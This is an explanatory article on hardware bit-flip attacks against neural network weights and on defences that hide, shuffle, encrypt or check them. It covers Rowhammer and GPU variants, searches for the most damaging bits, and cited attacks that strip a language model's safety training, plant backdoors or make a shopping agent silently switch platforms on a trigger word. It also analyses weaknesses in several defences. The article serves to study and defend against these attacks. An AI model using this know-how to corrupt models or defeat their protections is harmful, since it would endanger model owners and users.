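# Protecting neural networks from hardware faults by hiding parameters or by detecting and repairing damage

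## How flipped bits damage a neural network, and two ways to respond

A trained neural network is a large set of numbers, called parameters, held in computer memory. Most are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences the next, and the rest include biases and normalisation values. Memory holds each parameter as a short row of bits, and hardware sometimes flips a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The flip may come from an ageing chip or from an attacker who wants the model to fail. Most flips do little harm, but a few in the wrong places reduce the network to guessing or change its answers in a way the attacker has chosen.

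Defences fall into two main groups. The first hides the parameters, or their positions in memory, so that an attacker cannot work out which bits are worth flipping. The second detects and repairs the changes after bits have flipped. Which works better depends on what caused the flips, what the attacker knows and what the model's owner wants to protect.

### One flip in one weight

Networks usually learn with floating-point weights, which can take fractional values over a very wide range. To save memory and time, engineers often quantise the trained model, converting its weights to small integers, commonly of 8 bits. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) used a simple scheme that later papers adopted. It divides the largest weight in each layer by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every weight in the layer to a whole number of steps. Memory stores the weights as these whole numbers,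 and multiplying them by the layer's step size recovers the approximate weights.

The integers use two's complement, the standard binary code for signed numbers. From left to right, the eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the values whose bits are 1. So 5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping the leftmost bit, which decides the sign, gives 10000101, or −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. With a step size of 0.005, the weight changes from 0.025 to −0.615, almost the largest magnitude the layer can hold. Flipping the rightmost bit instead turns 5 into 4, a change of one step. The error doubles with each place to the left, which is why a defence such as *SANAI* (2026) protects only the leading bits.

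Flipping the sign bit moves any weight by 128 steps, so a small, unimportant weight becomes one of the largest in its layer. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) simulated 100 attacks of ten flips each on each of two ResNet image classifiers to see which bits a well-informed attacker picks. All 1,000 flips on ResNet-20 hit the sign bit, as did 913 of the 1,000 on ResNet-18. Most of the targeted weights had values between −32 and 32.

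Floating-point weights are more fragile than 8-bit integer weights, which cannot leave the range from −128 to 127. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and 23 bits for the remaining digits. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.75 gives roughly 2.6 × 10³⁸, which is far larger than anything the network adds to it. Rakin and colleagues found that one flip of this kind, in a randomly selected weight, was enough to disable a floating-point ResNet-18. Quantising weights to integers therefore gives some protection, but quantised models keep a few small groups of parameters at higher precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty et al., 2026) shows that flips in those parameters do far more damage.

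### Where the flips come from

Many faults are accidents. *ITHICA* (2026) distinguishes permanent faults, which come from manufacturing defects, design bugs and wear, from transient ones. A transient fault occurs when a neutron from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from the chip's own packaging, leaves behind enough charge to switch a circuit's state. Chips also run with a voltage safety margin, and trimming it to save resources raises the rate of bit errors, according to *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026). These accidents can cause silent data corruption, in which a value is wrong but no error is signalled. Such corruption is a growing concern for data centres.

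An attacker can cause similar faults on purpose. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) describes four methods: pushing voltage and clock frequency outside their specified range, adding extra pulses to the clock signal, aiming a laser at memory cells, and Rowhammer. The first three generally require physical access to the machine, but Rowhammer requires only the ability to run a program on it. Rowhammer was the most common method in the work the survey covered.

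Rowhammer is an attack on main memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every cell many times a second. Cells sit in rows, and reading any part of a row activates all of it. Activating one row rapidly and repeatedly drains charge from the rows beside it, and if enough drains before the next refresh, some of their bits flip.

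Shared computers rely on the operating system to stop one program from writing to another's memory. The operating system does this by controlling which addresses each program can use, but the disturbance passes between physical neighbours, so a program that only reads its own memory can alter another program's. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary by the researchers who first described the effect in 2014, reports it in 110 of 129 memory modules. Manufacturers responded with chips that refresh the neighbours of frequently accessed rows, but attackers found ways around this. Newer memory is also easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites figures showing that the number of activations needed for a flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

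Rowhammer can flip only certain memory cells, however, and their locations are fixed in each physical chip. One survey of 40 DDR4 modules, cited by Abumandour and colleagues, found a median of 33 flippable bits per million. To flip a particular bit of a weight, an attacker has to get it stored in one of those cells. Each precise flip takes effort, and DeepHammer, an early attack on neural networks with real Rowhammer flips, allowed at most 24. Researchers therefore tend to measure a defence by how many flips an attacker needs to get past it.

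For a decade, nearly all of this work concerned memory attached to ordinary processors, but most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* was the first demonstration on a separate GPU, an NVIDIA A6000, and produced only eight flips across four banks of its memory. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single 16-bit floating-point weight lowered the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker had ordinary user privileges on a GPU shared by several customers and that the card's error correction was off. *GPUThor* (2026) has since produced up to 23,500 times more flips and defeated error correction.

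### Chosen flips and random flips

A few chosen bit flips can ruin even a quantised model, whose limited range of weights had given reason to hope it was safe. Rakin and colleagues showed this in 2019 on ResNet-18 with ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories. Flipping 100 random bits of the 8-bit model lowered its accuracy by 0.6 of a percentage point. When they chose which bits to flip, 13 of the 93.5 million were enough to lower accuracy from 69.5% to below 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from blind guessing, and 11 were enough for the larger ResNet-50.

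Their method was the first bit search for quantised models. It runs a small batch of images through a copy of the model and computes gradients, which measure how steeply the model's error rises as each stored bit changes. The search tries flipping the most sensitive bit in each layer, keeps the flip that raises the error most, and repeats the process on the damaged model. So few flips suffice partly because an early error grows as it passes through the network. In the VGG16 classifier, 20 chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to chance, while 20 in the last layer left it at about 85%.

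The search depends on the true parameter values, because gradients computed from wrong values identify the wrong bits. Without the true values, on these numbers, the attacker is back to needing a hundred flips to lower accuracy by half a point. Defences that conceal the parameters rely on this difference.

The gap is real but less clear-cut than the early experiments suggest. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, giving each bit a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. The model broke down in 26 of 500 trials, and in the cases they traced, flipping a single bit could reproduce the collapse. However, the error rate was extreme, equivalent to about 860,000 flips per trial on a model about four times the size. A handful of random flips in quantised weights still poses a small risk.

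Chosen flips can also cause subtler damage than wrecking a model. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) flipped 27 of 88 million bits to make ResNet-18 label every picture of a hen as a goose while it still classified 59% of the other images correctly. For language models, *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) reports that earlier attacks ruined a model with one flip or removed its safety training with fewer than 25. Its own attack plants false answers to selected questions with fewer than 50 flips.

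### What the attacker knows

Researchers make very different assumptions about the attacker, and a defence that holds under one set may fail under another. Four kinds of knowledge matter:

- The architecture, meaning the layers, their shapes and their order. It is often public. Otherwise an attacker may recover it from side channels, such as the timing of a computation on a shared machine, or by querying the model.
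- The parameter values. Anyone can download those of an open model, whereas those of a private one have to leak first. A bit search usually needs some sample data as well.
- The memory positions, both where a chosen bit sits within the stored model and which physical cell ends up holding it.
- The defence, including its method and, if it has one, its secret key.

Attacks have almost always needed the second and third items. Abumandour and colleagues compare ten earlier attacks. The eight that target parameters require knowing at least some of the weights, and all ten, including the two that target program code, require flipping specific bits. Their own attack needs neither, which is a serious problem for concealment.

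On the fourth item, a defence that works only while nobody knows about it is worth little. Defences should therefore be tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and plans around it. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) give the attacker the original model, its weights and the full details of their method, and withhold only the random numbers that the defence draws as it runs. Similarly, the attacker in Li and colleagues' work knows that a checksum guards the weights, but doesn't know the secret key used to compute it.

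Papers define the usual labels for these assumptions differently, so claims of "white-box" robustness can mean different things. Rakin and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if they have the weights and gradients. Liu and Chen call that attacker "gray-box" and reserve "white-box" for one who also knows the defence and its settings.

### What the defender wants to protect

Experiments most often measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to targeted misbehaviour because a careful attacker leaves the model's overall score nearly unchanged. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) flip bits in a shopping agent, a language model that makes purchases using outside tools. Whenever a trigger word appears, the agent uses one sales platform instead of another, but its final recommendation to the user stays the same.

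Defending against one kind of attack can make another easier. Retraining a model so that its weights are only −1 or +1 forces an attacker who wants general failure to flip many times more bits. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Aegis* that the same change made it easier to plant a backdoor, which ties a wrong answer to a hidden trigger. The backdoor attack took 50 flips on the retrained model, compared with 206 on the original.

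Some owners care most about availability. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) uses bit flips to trap language models in endless generation, which ties up the hardware whether or not the text makes sense. A defence can also reduce availability if it halts the model at every alarm and waits for a clean copy. A company that has spent heavily on training may want to keep the parameters secret for commercial reasons unrelated to bit flips, and checking weights for changes doesn't keep them secret.

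### Two points at which to intervene

An attacker first learns about the model, then chooses which bits of its parameters to flip, and flips them. The model then computes with wrong values.

A concealment defence tries to stop an attacker from choosing which bits to flip. It may encrypt the weights, shuffle them or move them about in memory, so that the attacker's calculations no longer match the memory's contents. The flips still happen, but they land more or less at random, which Yan and colleagues state as their aim. Their defence inserts dummy operations at random to shift the addresses of the vulnerable bits, which they estimate make up under 0.01% of the total. Concealment can therefore protect a model only to the extent that random flips are harmless to it, and only while the secret is kept. It also doesn't protect against cosmic rays, which flip bits at random anyway.

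Detection and recovery repairs the damage after bits flip. While the model is still undamaged, the defender records reference values, such as checksums of groups of weights or the correct outputs for known inputs. Later checks compare the running model with these values. If something differs, the system restores the original data or limits the damage, for instance by setting the suspect weights to zero. The checks don't depend on what caused the flip, so they can catch errors from both ageing chips and attackers. However, they add repeated computation while the model runs, and the reference values must be stored somewhere safe. The model may also give wrong answers between the flip and the next check.

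Research papers often group defences differently. Yan and colleagues, for example, divide earlier defences into those that redesign the model and those that check its integrity, which puts shuffling in the same class as retraining. Grouping defences by the step they interrupt is more useful for judging what they cover, because shuffling fails once the attacker learns the order, while retraining doesn't rely on a secret order.

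A third option, hardening, makes each flip matter less instead of hiding or repairing the bits. Retraining is one form of it. In *Aegis*, Wang and colleagues harden a network by letting it produce its output from randomly selected intermediate layers, which cut the success rate of targeted attacks by a factor of five to ten. Liu and Chen instead rotate the weights and the signals those weights multiply, without retraining, so that no single weight acts alone on an unusually strong signal. A known failure that had taken one bit flip then took thousands to reproduce.

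## Hiding where the weights sit in memory

A bit search gives the attacker a list of positions, such as the sign bit of the model's 5,000th byte. If the defender then moves the weights in memory, the list points to the wrong bits, even when the attacker knows the value of every weight. These defences hide positions rather than values, so they can protect openly published models. They have to move the weights without changing the model's answers, and before an attacker can find out where the weights are.

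### One network, many layouts

Weights can be moved because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. For example, a network might have two inputs, three hidden units (A, B and C) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its two weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero, a common rule called ReLU. A has the weights 5 and −3, B has 2 and 7, and C has −4 and 1. The output unit multiplies the results from A, B and C by 6, −1 and 3 respectively and adds the products. For the inputs 2 and 1, A gives 7, B gives 11, and C gives 0 because its total is −7. The output is 6 × 7 − 1 × 11 + 3 × 0 = 31.

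If memory holds B first, then C, then A, and the output's weights follow the same order, the sum has the same terms and still comes to 31. A dummy unit Z, whose incoming and outgoing weights are all 0, doesn't change the sum either, but it takes up space and pushes later weights along. With one byte per weight, the three layouts look like this:

| Byte | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
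|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (A, B, C) | 5 | −3 | 2 | **7** | −4 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 3 | | | |
| Reordered (B, C, A) | 2 | **7** | −4 | 1 | 5 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 6 | | | |
| Padded (A, Z, B, C) | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **7** | −4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

Reordering the units moves B's weight of 7 from byte 3 to byte 1, and adding Z moves it to byte 5. An attacker might flip the sign bit of byte 3, expecting to turn the 7 into −121. In the original layout, this makes B's total negative, so B gives 0 and the network's output rises to 42. In the reordered network, the flip turns C's weight of 1 into −127, and in the padded network it turns one of Z's zeros into −128. The output stays at 31 in both cases, because C was already giving 0 and Z doesn't affect the output. With other inputs, C's damaged weight would affect the output.

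The same holds for any two successive layers with weights W₁ and W₂, which compute W₂φ(W₁x), where φ applies ReLU to each unit separately. Reordering the units multiplies W₁ by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column, and multiplies W₂ by its transpose Pᵀ, so the network computes W₂Pᵀφ(PW₁x). Since φ applies the same function to every unit, this equals W₂PᵀPφ(W₁x), which is the original output because PᵀP is the identity.

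Image classifiers usually arrange their units in channels. Each channel comes from one filter, a block of weights that the network slides across the image. A defender therefore moves or adds whole filters.

### Inserting dummies at random

ObfusBFA, the defence by Yan and colleagues, pads a model with dummies in four steps:

1. The defender searches for vulnerable weights much as an attacker would, by computing gradients on test data and recording the positions of the weights with the largest ones. No retraining is necessary.
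2. A program goes through the model and inserts a random number of dummies before every vulnerable element. Elsewhere it inserts them with a lower, preset probability, in case the attacker picks bits that the search missed.
3. The program repeats the search on the padded model. If any vulnerable address appears in both the old and the new list, it tries another random pattern.
4. The defender renews the pattern periodically, for example every 10 minutes. Several copies of the model can take turns, so that the service keeps running.

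The check in the third step matters because padding could by chance move one sensitive weight to where another used to be, and the attacker's old list would then still work.

Some of the dummies ObfusBFA adds are units with zero weights. Others are layers that pass their input through unchanged, which works with ReLU because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. ObfusBFA also pads program code with instructions that do nothing, to guard against bit flips in code libraries.

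Operating systems already randomise memory more crudely. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads a program at a different address each time it starts, but it moves memory in whole pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and keeps the contents of each page in order. The weight at byte 10,000 of a model is therefore always at byte 1,808 of the model's third page. A Rowhammer attacker can target a weight using its page and its position within that page, and Yan and colleagues cite earlier attacks that reliably flipped chosen bits despite ASLR. A dummy filter of 144 weights earlier in the model would move the same weight to byte 1,952 of the page.

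In tests, padding alone changed accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. Ten chosen bit flips cut an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.84% to 0.10%, while the padded model scored 75.85% after the attack. Padding protected ResNet-20, a smaller classifier, slightly less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Thirty flips cut its accuracy from 85.36% to 11.46% without padding and to 82.53% with it. Three targeted attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against five unprotected classifiers. Against the padded versions, they succeeded less than 11% of the time in 14 of the 15 combinations of attack and classifier, and 21.4% of the time in the other.

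The 2026 version of the paper adds language models. Yan and colleagues tested an attack that raises the cost of running a model. With 4 to 30 bit flips, it succeeded at least 97% of the time on two Qwen1.5 models and Llama-2-7B, but it never succeeded after they padded the models. They put dummies only in the feed-forward layers because dummies in the attention layers would interfere with the stored intermediate results that speed up text generation.

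Both versions also test an adaptive attacker who flips every position within a set distance of each original target, up to 11 places in either direction. Accuracy stayed within 10 points of normal, and targeted attacks succeeded at most 22.9% of the time.

However, this was an easy test for the defence. In ResNet-20 even the smallest dummy filter adds 27 weights (three colour channels times a 3 × 3 grid), and most add at least 144, so a search of 11 places does not reach the weight's new position. Widening the search from 3 places to 11 hardly changed the targeted success rates, which fits this explanation. A better-informed attacker would try jumps of one or more whole filters. Yan and colleagues tried similar jumps against their padding of program code, where compilers align instructions in 16-byte steps, but not against padded weights. Weights near the start of a model have the fewest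 dummies ahead of them, so they have the fewest possible new positions. Flips in early layers can also do the most damage, as they did in VGG16.

Padding slowed ResNet-20 by 6.6%. The 2026 version also estimates an average slowdown of under 1%, because dummies make up at most 0.5% of the model. But in its tests against larger attacks, the measured slowdown was 5.2% to 7.3%.

### Shuffling channels and moving memory rows

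Reordering a network's channels hides where its weights sit without making the model larger. *HammerDodger*, by Gongye, Luo and colleagues, randomly reorders each layer's output channels and applies the same order to the next layer's inputs. Any normalisation values attached to a channel move with it, and where a shortcut adds two layers' outputs, both layers need the same order. The first layer's inputs and the last layer's outputs keep their order because they correspond to the image's colours and the answer labels. Shuffling ResNet-18 takes 14 milliseconds. With the defence running, the model processed 85.1 images a second, compared with 86.3 without it.

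A layer with 64 channels has 64! possible orders, or about 10⁸⁹, but the protection is weaker than that number suggests because an attacker who wants one particular weight only has to guess where that weight went. In the first layer of ResNet-18, which has 64 output channels and fixed inputs, the chance of guessing right is 1 in 64. In a later layer with 64 shuffled inputs and 64 shuffled outputs, it is 1 in 4,096. An attacker who needs only one flip can therefore keep guessing, though guessing will almost never get all the flips right in an attack that needs ten particular ones.

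*DeepShuffle*, by Luo, Rakin and colleagues, uses the same kind of shuffle against a different threat, on an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) that several cloud customers share. The attacker disturbs the chip's power supply to corrupt weights on their way into the chip, and finds the most damaging moments by trial and error, without knowing the weights. The defense reshuffles before every inference (each run of the model), so what the attacker learned from one attempt may not apply to the next.

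The results varied widely between models. VGG-11's accuracy fell from 90% to 12% after 241 rounds of attack without the defence, but was still 72.8% after 1,000 rounds with it. ResNet-20 withstood 456 rounds instead of 68, and the compact MobileNet-V2 only 20 instead of 2. Luo and colleagues count ResNet-18 as a success because 1,000 rounds didn't reduce its accuracy to that of the undefended model after an attack, but it still fell from 69.5% to 6.84%, which would make the model useless in practice. Shuffling added 2.4% to 2.8% to the running time.

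The memory chip can also move data, one row at a time. Copying a row restores its charge, so a Rowhammer attacker has to start again. *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) uses this effect to protect rows that hold sensitive weights. The memory controller swaps a sensitive row with a randomly chosen one in three copies, using a spare row as temporary storage. It then copies a less important row into the spare row, which refreshes the less important row too. Each copy takes about 90 nanoseconds, and the data never leaves the chip.

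Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can see where the sensitive row has gone and will follow it. DNN-Defender therefore relies on constantly moving the row at speed rather than on keeping its location secret. To choose which rows to protect, the defender runs the attacker's bit search many times on a copy of the model, each time skipping the bits found in earlier runs.

In simulation, a protected ResNet-20 kept its full accuracy of 91.71% after 1,150 attempted flips, while 20 flips reduced the unprotected model to 10.90%. But the defender had protected as many vulnerable bits as the attacker tried to flip. An attacker who exhausts the protected bits can still do damage by flipping others, although with 24,000 bits of VGG-11 protected, further flips did roughly as much damage as random ones. Zhou and colleagues estimate that breaking the defence would take about 1,180 days on memory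 that needs 4,000 activations for a flip. As that threshold drops from 8,000 activations to 1,000, the number of flips the defence can resist falls from about 55,000 to 7,000, which is a concern because newer memory is easier to disturb. The extra circuitry takes up only 0.02% of the chip's area, but the memory controller has to support the copying, so a customer renting a machine can't install the defence alone.

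### Misplaced flips can still do harm

Padding and shuffling rely on misplaced bit flips being nearly harmless, as random flips in quantised models usually are. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found in *DeepHammer* that a single random flip made no visible difference 99% of the time.

An attacker's bit flips in a shuffled model aren't entirely random, though. Dummies and shuffled channels move whole weights, so a flip aimed at the sign bit of one 8-bit weight still hits a sign bit, but in another weight. Only about one in eight random flips hits a sign bit, so tests with random flips understate the damage from an attack that misses its target.

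RREC, a defence that Yan and colleagues compare with their own, deals with this by rotating the bits within each weight. Rotating 5, or 00000101, three places to the left gives 00101000. If the attacker then flips the leftmost stored bit, rotating back gives 00010101, or 21. Flipping the true sign bit would have given −123. RREC slows the model by 5.8% and increases the number of attack rounds needed by 1,452%, compared with 571% for DeepShuffle and 160,831% for ObfusBFA. These percentages aren't a fair ranking of the defences, because Yan and colleagues took some of them from the original papers. DeepShuffle's figure is the rise from 68 to 456 rounds in the FPGA attack, which doesn't involve Rowhammer.

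HammerDodger's tests show that flips can still do damage when they miss their intended weights. Gongye and colleagues generated 20 sets of chosen flips for each model and tried them against 4,000 random channel orders. Average accuracy stayed high, but the gap between the best and worst cases was large because some flips landed on other sensitive weights. They therefore added a monitor to detect damage and recover from it. The monitor runs 20 reference images in rotation and reloads a clean model when the outputs drift too far. For the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, one to three flips were enough to make reloads frequent.

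Larger attacks also reduce a padded model's accuracy. Yan and colleagues measured 69.45% accuracy for the padded ResNet-50 after 156 chosen flips, more than six points below normal. The dummies are also new targets. A single flip in a unit like Z does nothing, since either its result or its outgoing weight is still zero, but a flip in a pass-through layer alters signals that the network uses. Yan and colleagues saw no dummy hit in their tests. They exclude attacks that flip arbitrary bits from the defence's scope, so the defence remains open to Abumandour and colleagues' attack, which needs no exact positions.

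### Keeping the layout secret

ObfusBFA's random choices must stay secret, like the key in keyed interleaving, which some checksum schemes use to hide how they group weights. In DeepHammer, Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the model's weight file but not change it. If the defender saved the padded or shuffled model to such a file, the attacker could read the new layout. HammerDodger avoids this by reading the original file and loading the weights into memory in shuffled order, so the original order never appears in memory. These defenses don't help against an attacker with full control of the machine, who could overwrite the weights without Rowhammer.

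An attacker might also infer the layout from side channels. Yan and colleagues reproduced one model-extraction attack and found that it recovered bit locations with only 0.7% accuracy. They argue that known side channels reveal layers but not individual bits.

That argument is weaker for padding than for shuffling. Each layer's starting address in memory depends on the sizes of all the layers before it, so an attacker who can measure the padded layers' widths can work out how far later layers have moved. The attacker still wouldn't know where the dummies are within a layer, but would have fewer possibilities to try. Shuffling doesn't change any widths, so measuring them reveals nothing about the new order.

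### The race between renewal and attack

Renewing the layout limits how long a leaked layout stays useful, because an attacker must learn the layout and then flip the bits before the next renewal. ObfusBFA suggests renewing it every 10 minutes, an interval that depends on how long the flips take.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Yan and colleagues give two very different estimates of how long a Rowhammer attack takes. They write "multiple hours" when they propose the 10-minute interval, but in their security analysis they write that the attacker may need "dozens of seconds", citing DeepHammer. In the 2026 version, they keep the interval and the estimate of hours but drop the estimate of seconds.

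If an attack takes two hours, the layout changes 12 times before it finishes, so even an immediate leak of the layout is of little use to the attacker. If it takes 30 seconds, an attacker could spend nine minutes of a 10-minute interval working out the layout and still have time to finish. To protect against an immediate leak, the defender would have to change the layout more often than every 30 seconds.

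The measured evidence supports the shorter times. Yao and colleagues report that their attack succeeded within a few minutes. They cite earlier work in which a single flip could take days, but their faster method has superseded it. If the layout is renewed every 10 minutes and the flips take five, an attacker has another five minutes to discover the layout. A 10-minute interval is therefore too long to serve as a backup when secrecy fails, and is adequate only while the layout stays secret, when renewal matters least.

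HammerDodger's interval is much safer. Gongye and colleagues assume that the attacker locates the moved weights instantly and needs dozens of seconds to flip bits in one row, so they shuffle every second. DeepShuffle protects less when it shuffles less often. In a test with a stronger search, Luo and colleagues found that the attacker needed 193 rounds when they shuffled before every inference, 93 before every second one and 73 before every fifth, compared with 16 without shuffling.

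Building each new layout from a clean copy of the model removes earlier bit flips, so the attacker has to make all the flips an attack needs before the next renewal. If the defender instead shuffles the weights already in memory, the flips move with them, and the damage builds up until something triggers a reload.

Frequent renewal is practical for small classifiers, and ObfusBFA could run more often than every 10 minutes, since Yan and colleagues need only 0.2 seconds on average to choose a pattern. Renewal is harder for large language models because the defender also has to rewrite the weights, and Yan and colleagues don't report how long that takes on the 7-billion-parameter model they tested. HammerDodger took 14 milliseconds to shuffle ResNet-18's 11.7 million parameters on an ordinary workstation. At the same rate, shuffling 7 billion parameters would take about 8.4 seconds, so shuffling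 every second would be impossible without much faster hardware or code.

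## Encrypting the weights, and what a flipped bit does after decryption

Padding and shuffling hide where the weights are but leave their values readable, whereas encryption hides the values. Many server processors can now encrypt everything they write to main memory, and cloud companies rent out machines that use this to keep a customer's model private. Encryption hides the true parameter values that a bit search needs, but it doesn't stop bits in memory from flipping, and the processor decrypts whatever is in memory. Depending on the method of encryption, one flip can ruin sixteen weights or change exactly the bit the attacker chose.

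### What memory encryption hides, and from whom

A circuit between the processor and its memory encrypts data going to memory and decrypts it coming back, using a key that software can't read. Data inside the processor stays unencrypted, so programs run unchanged (Intel, 2026). When the whole machine uses one key, encryption protects against a thief who removes the memory modules but does little against a malicious program, because the circuit decrypts data for any program that has permission to read its address.

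Cloud customers also want protection from the provider. Their software runs in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but is controlled by the provider's hypervisor program. A trusted execution environment, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, gives each virtual machine its own key and blocks access from outside, including by the hypervisor. Before loading a model, the customer can request a signed report of what the hardware is running, a step called attestation.

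This hides the weights from the provider and its other customers, but not from other programs in the same virtual machine. Wilke explains in a doctoral dissertation that TDX stops other software from reading or writing the encrypted data, while SEV-SNP stops only writing. AMD lists "ciphertext hiding" among the features of its newer EPYC 8005 processors.

Someone with equipment attached to the memory bus can still gradually build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings, because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Researchers did this in an attack called WireTap and later extended it to current DDR5 memory. Intel (2025) treats such physical attacks as out of scope. Weights can also leak through side channels even when they are encrypted.

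### Encryption on graphics processors

The weights of most large models are stored in GPU memory, and it is less clear how well GPUs protect that memory. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, introduced a confidential mode that encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU, but the weights remain unencrypted in the card's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), behind access controls.

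Sources disagree about the next generation, Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) credits the B100 with HBM encryption, but its authors couldn't rent one in confidential mode to test. According to *CloakLM* (2026), HBM in both generations stores the weights unencrypted, because encryption would slow every access too much. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), doesn't settle the matter. It describes encryption on the links into and out of the GPU, and on Blackwell between GPUs, but mentions keys for "GPU memories" only in passing. An owner should therefore assume HBM is unencrypted unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

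At least one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, does encrypt its memory. It uses separate memory chips instead of HBM, and NVIDIA encrypts all traffic between the GPU and those chips. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to protect "memory" but doesn't specify how.

If the memory is unencrypted, a flip changes a weight just as it would on an ordinary card, and access controls don't stop Rowhammer. The confidential modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe still help, because they assign each GPU to a single virtual machine. Another customer can't run a hammering program on the same card the way the attacker in *GPUHammer* did, but a malicious user inside the same virtual machine could.

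### Secret data can still change

Encryption alone provides secrecy, so nobody without the key can read the data, but not integrity, which would prevent anyone from changing it unnoticed. AES, the standard cipher for this purpose, works on blocks of 128 bits, and any 128 bits decrypt to some other 128 bits. If an encrypted block of weights is changed, it still decrypts to valid but wrong weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that changes to encrypted data can cause silent errors for this reason.

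A mode of operation specifies how to apply AES to data longer than one block. Intel and recent AMD processors use a mode called XTS for main memory. NIST, the US standards agency, approved XTS in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010), but only for storage devices. *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (NIST, 2026), which announces a draft revision, keeps that restriction. XTS has no built-in check for changes to the encrypted data because its designers wanted that data to take up no more space than the original.

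Processor makers advertise "integrity", but often in a narrower sense. For AMD, it means that the hypervisor can't overwrite a virtual machine's encrypted data. Intel's "logical integrity" mode marks each 64-byte line of memory with its type of owner and blocks a read if the mark is wrong. A Rowhammer flip in the data doesn't change the mark, so the processor decrypts the damaged line and continues. According to Intel, checking the data itself requires a separate "cryptographic integrity" mode, which uses authentication tags. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) nevertheless credits TDX hardware with detecting corrupted memory in general.

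### One flip in two encryption modes

Suppose a 128-bit block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, and one of its encrypted bits flips. Error-correcting memory works on the encrypted data, so a flip it corrects does no harm. The cases below assume the flip goes uncorrected.

XTS computes a mask T from the block's address. It combines the mask with the plain block P, encrypts the result and applies the mask again:

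C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Decryption runs the same steps backwards, so P = D(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T. A good cipher spreads any change in its input over the whole output, so flipping one bit of C gives each of the 128 decrypted bits an even chance of being wrong. *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023) shows that the error does not spread to other blocks.

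On average, 64 bits change, including eight of the sixteen sign bits. Each weight has a 1 in 256 chance of keeping its value, so all sixteen change about 94% of the time. The new values are effectively random between −128 and 127.

Counter mode instead encrypts a series of counter values to produce a stream of random-looking bits, O, and XORs the stream with the plaintext P to get the ciphertext C = P ⊕ O. Decryption XORs C with the same stream. The cipher never processes the data itself, so a flipped bit in C flips only the bit in the same position of P.

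For example, a weight of 7 is 00000111. If the stream's next eight bits are 10110010, memory holds 10110101. Without knowing the key or the weight's value, an attacker can flip the leftmost bit in memory, giving 00110101, which decrypts to 10000111, or −121.

The table compares the two modes. The scrambled values are invented but typical.

| Weight | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th | 11th | 12th | 13th | 14th | 15th | 16th |
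|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | −3 | 2 | 7 | −4 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 8 | −6 | 4 | −5 | 2 |
| XTS, any one flip | −91 | 44 | 113 | −20 | 67 | −118 | 8 | −55 | −73 | 102 | 31 | 90 | −126 | 59 | 86 | 37 |
| Counter mode, sign bit of the 4th weight | 5 | −3 | 2 | **−121** | −4 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 8 | −6 | 4 | −5 | 2 |

XTS encryption makes accidental bit flips more damaging. In Rakin and colleagues' test, 100 random flips barely affected an unencrypted 8-bit ResNet-18, and about 12 of them would have hit sign bits. Under XTS, 100 uncorrected flips in separate blocks would change about 800 sign bits, so the test result doesn't carry over to XTS-encrypted weights.

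Floating-point models fare even worse. A block holds four 32-bit weights, and a quarter of all 32-bit patterns represent magnitudes above 10¹⁹ or aren't usable numbers. One flipped bit in an encrypted block therefore has a 68% chance of producing at least one such weight after decryption.

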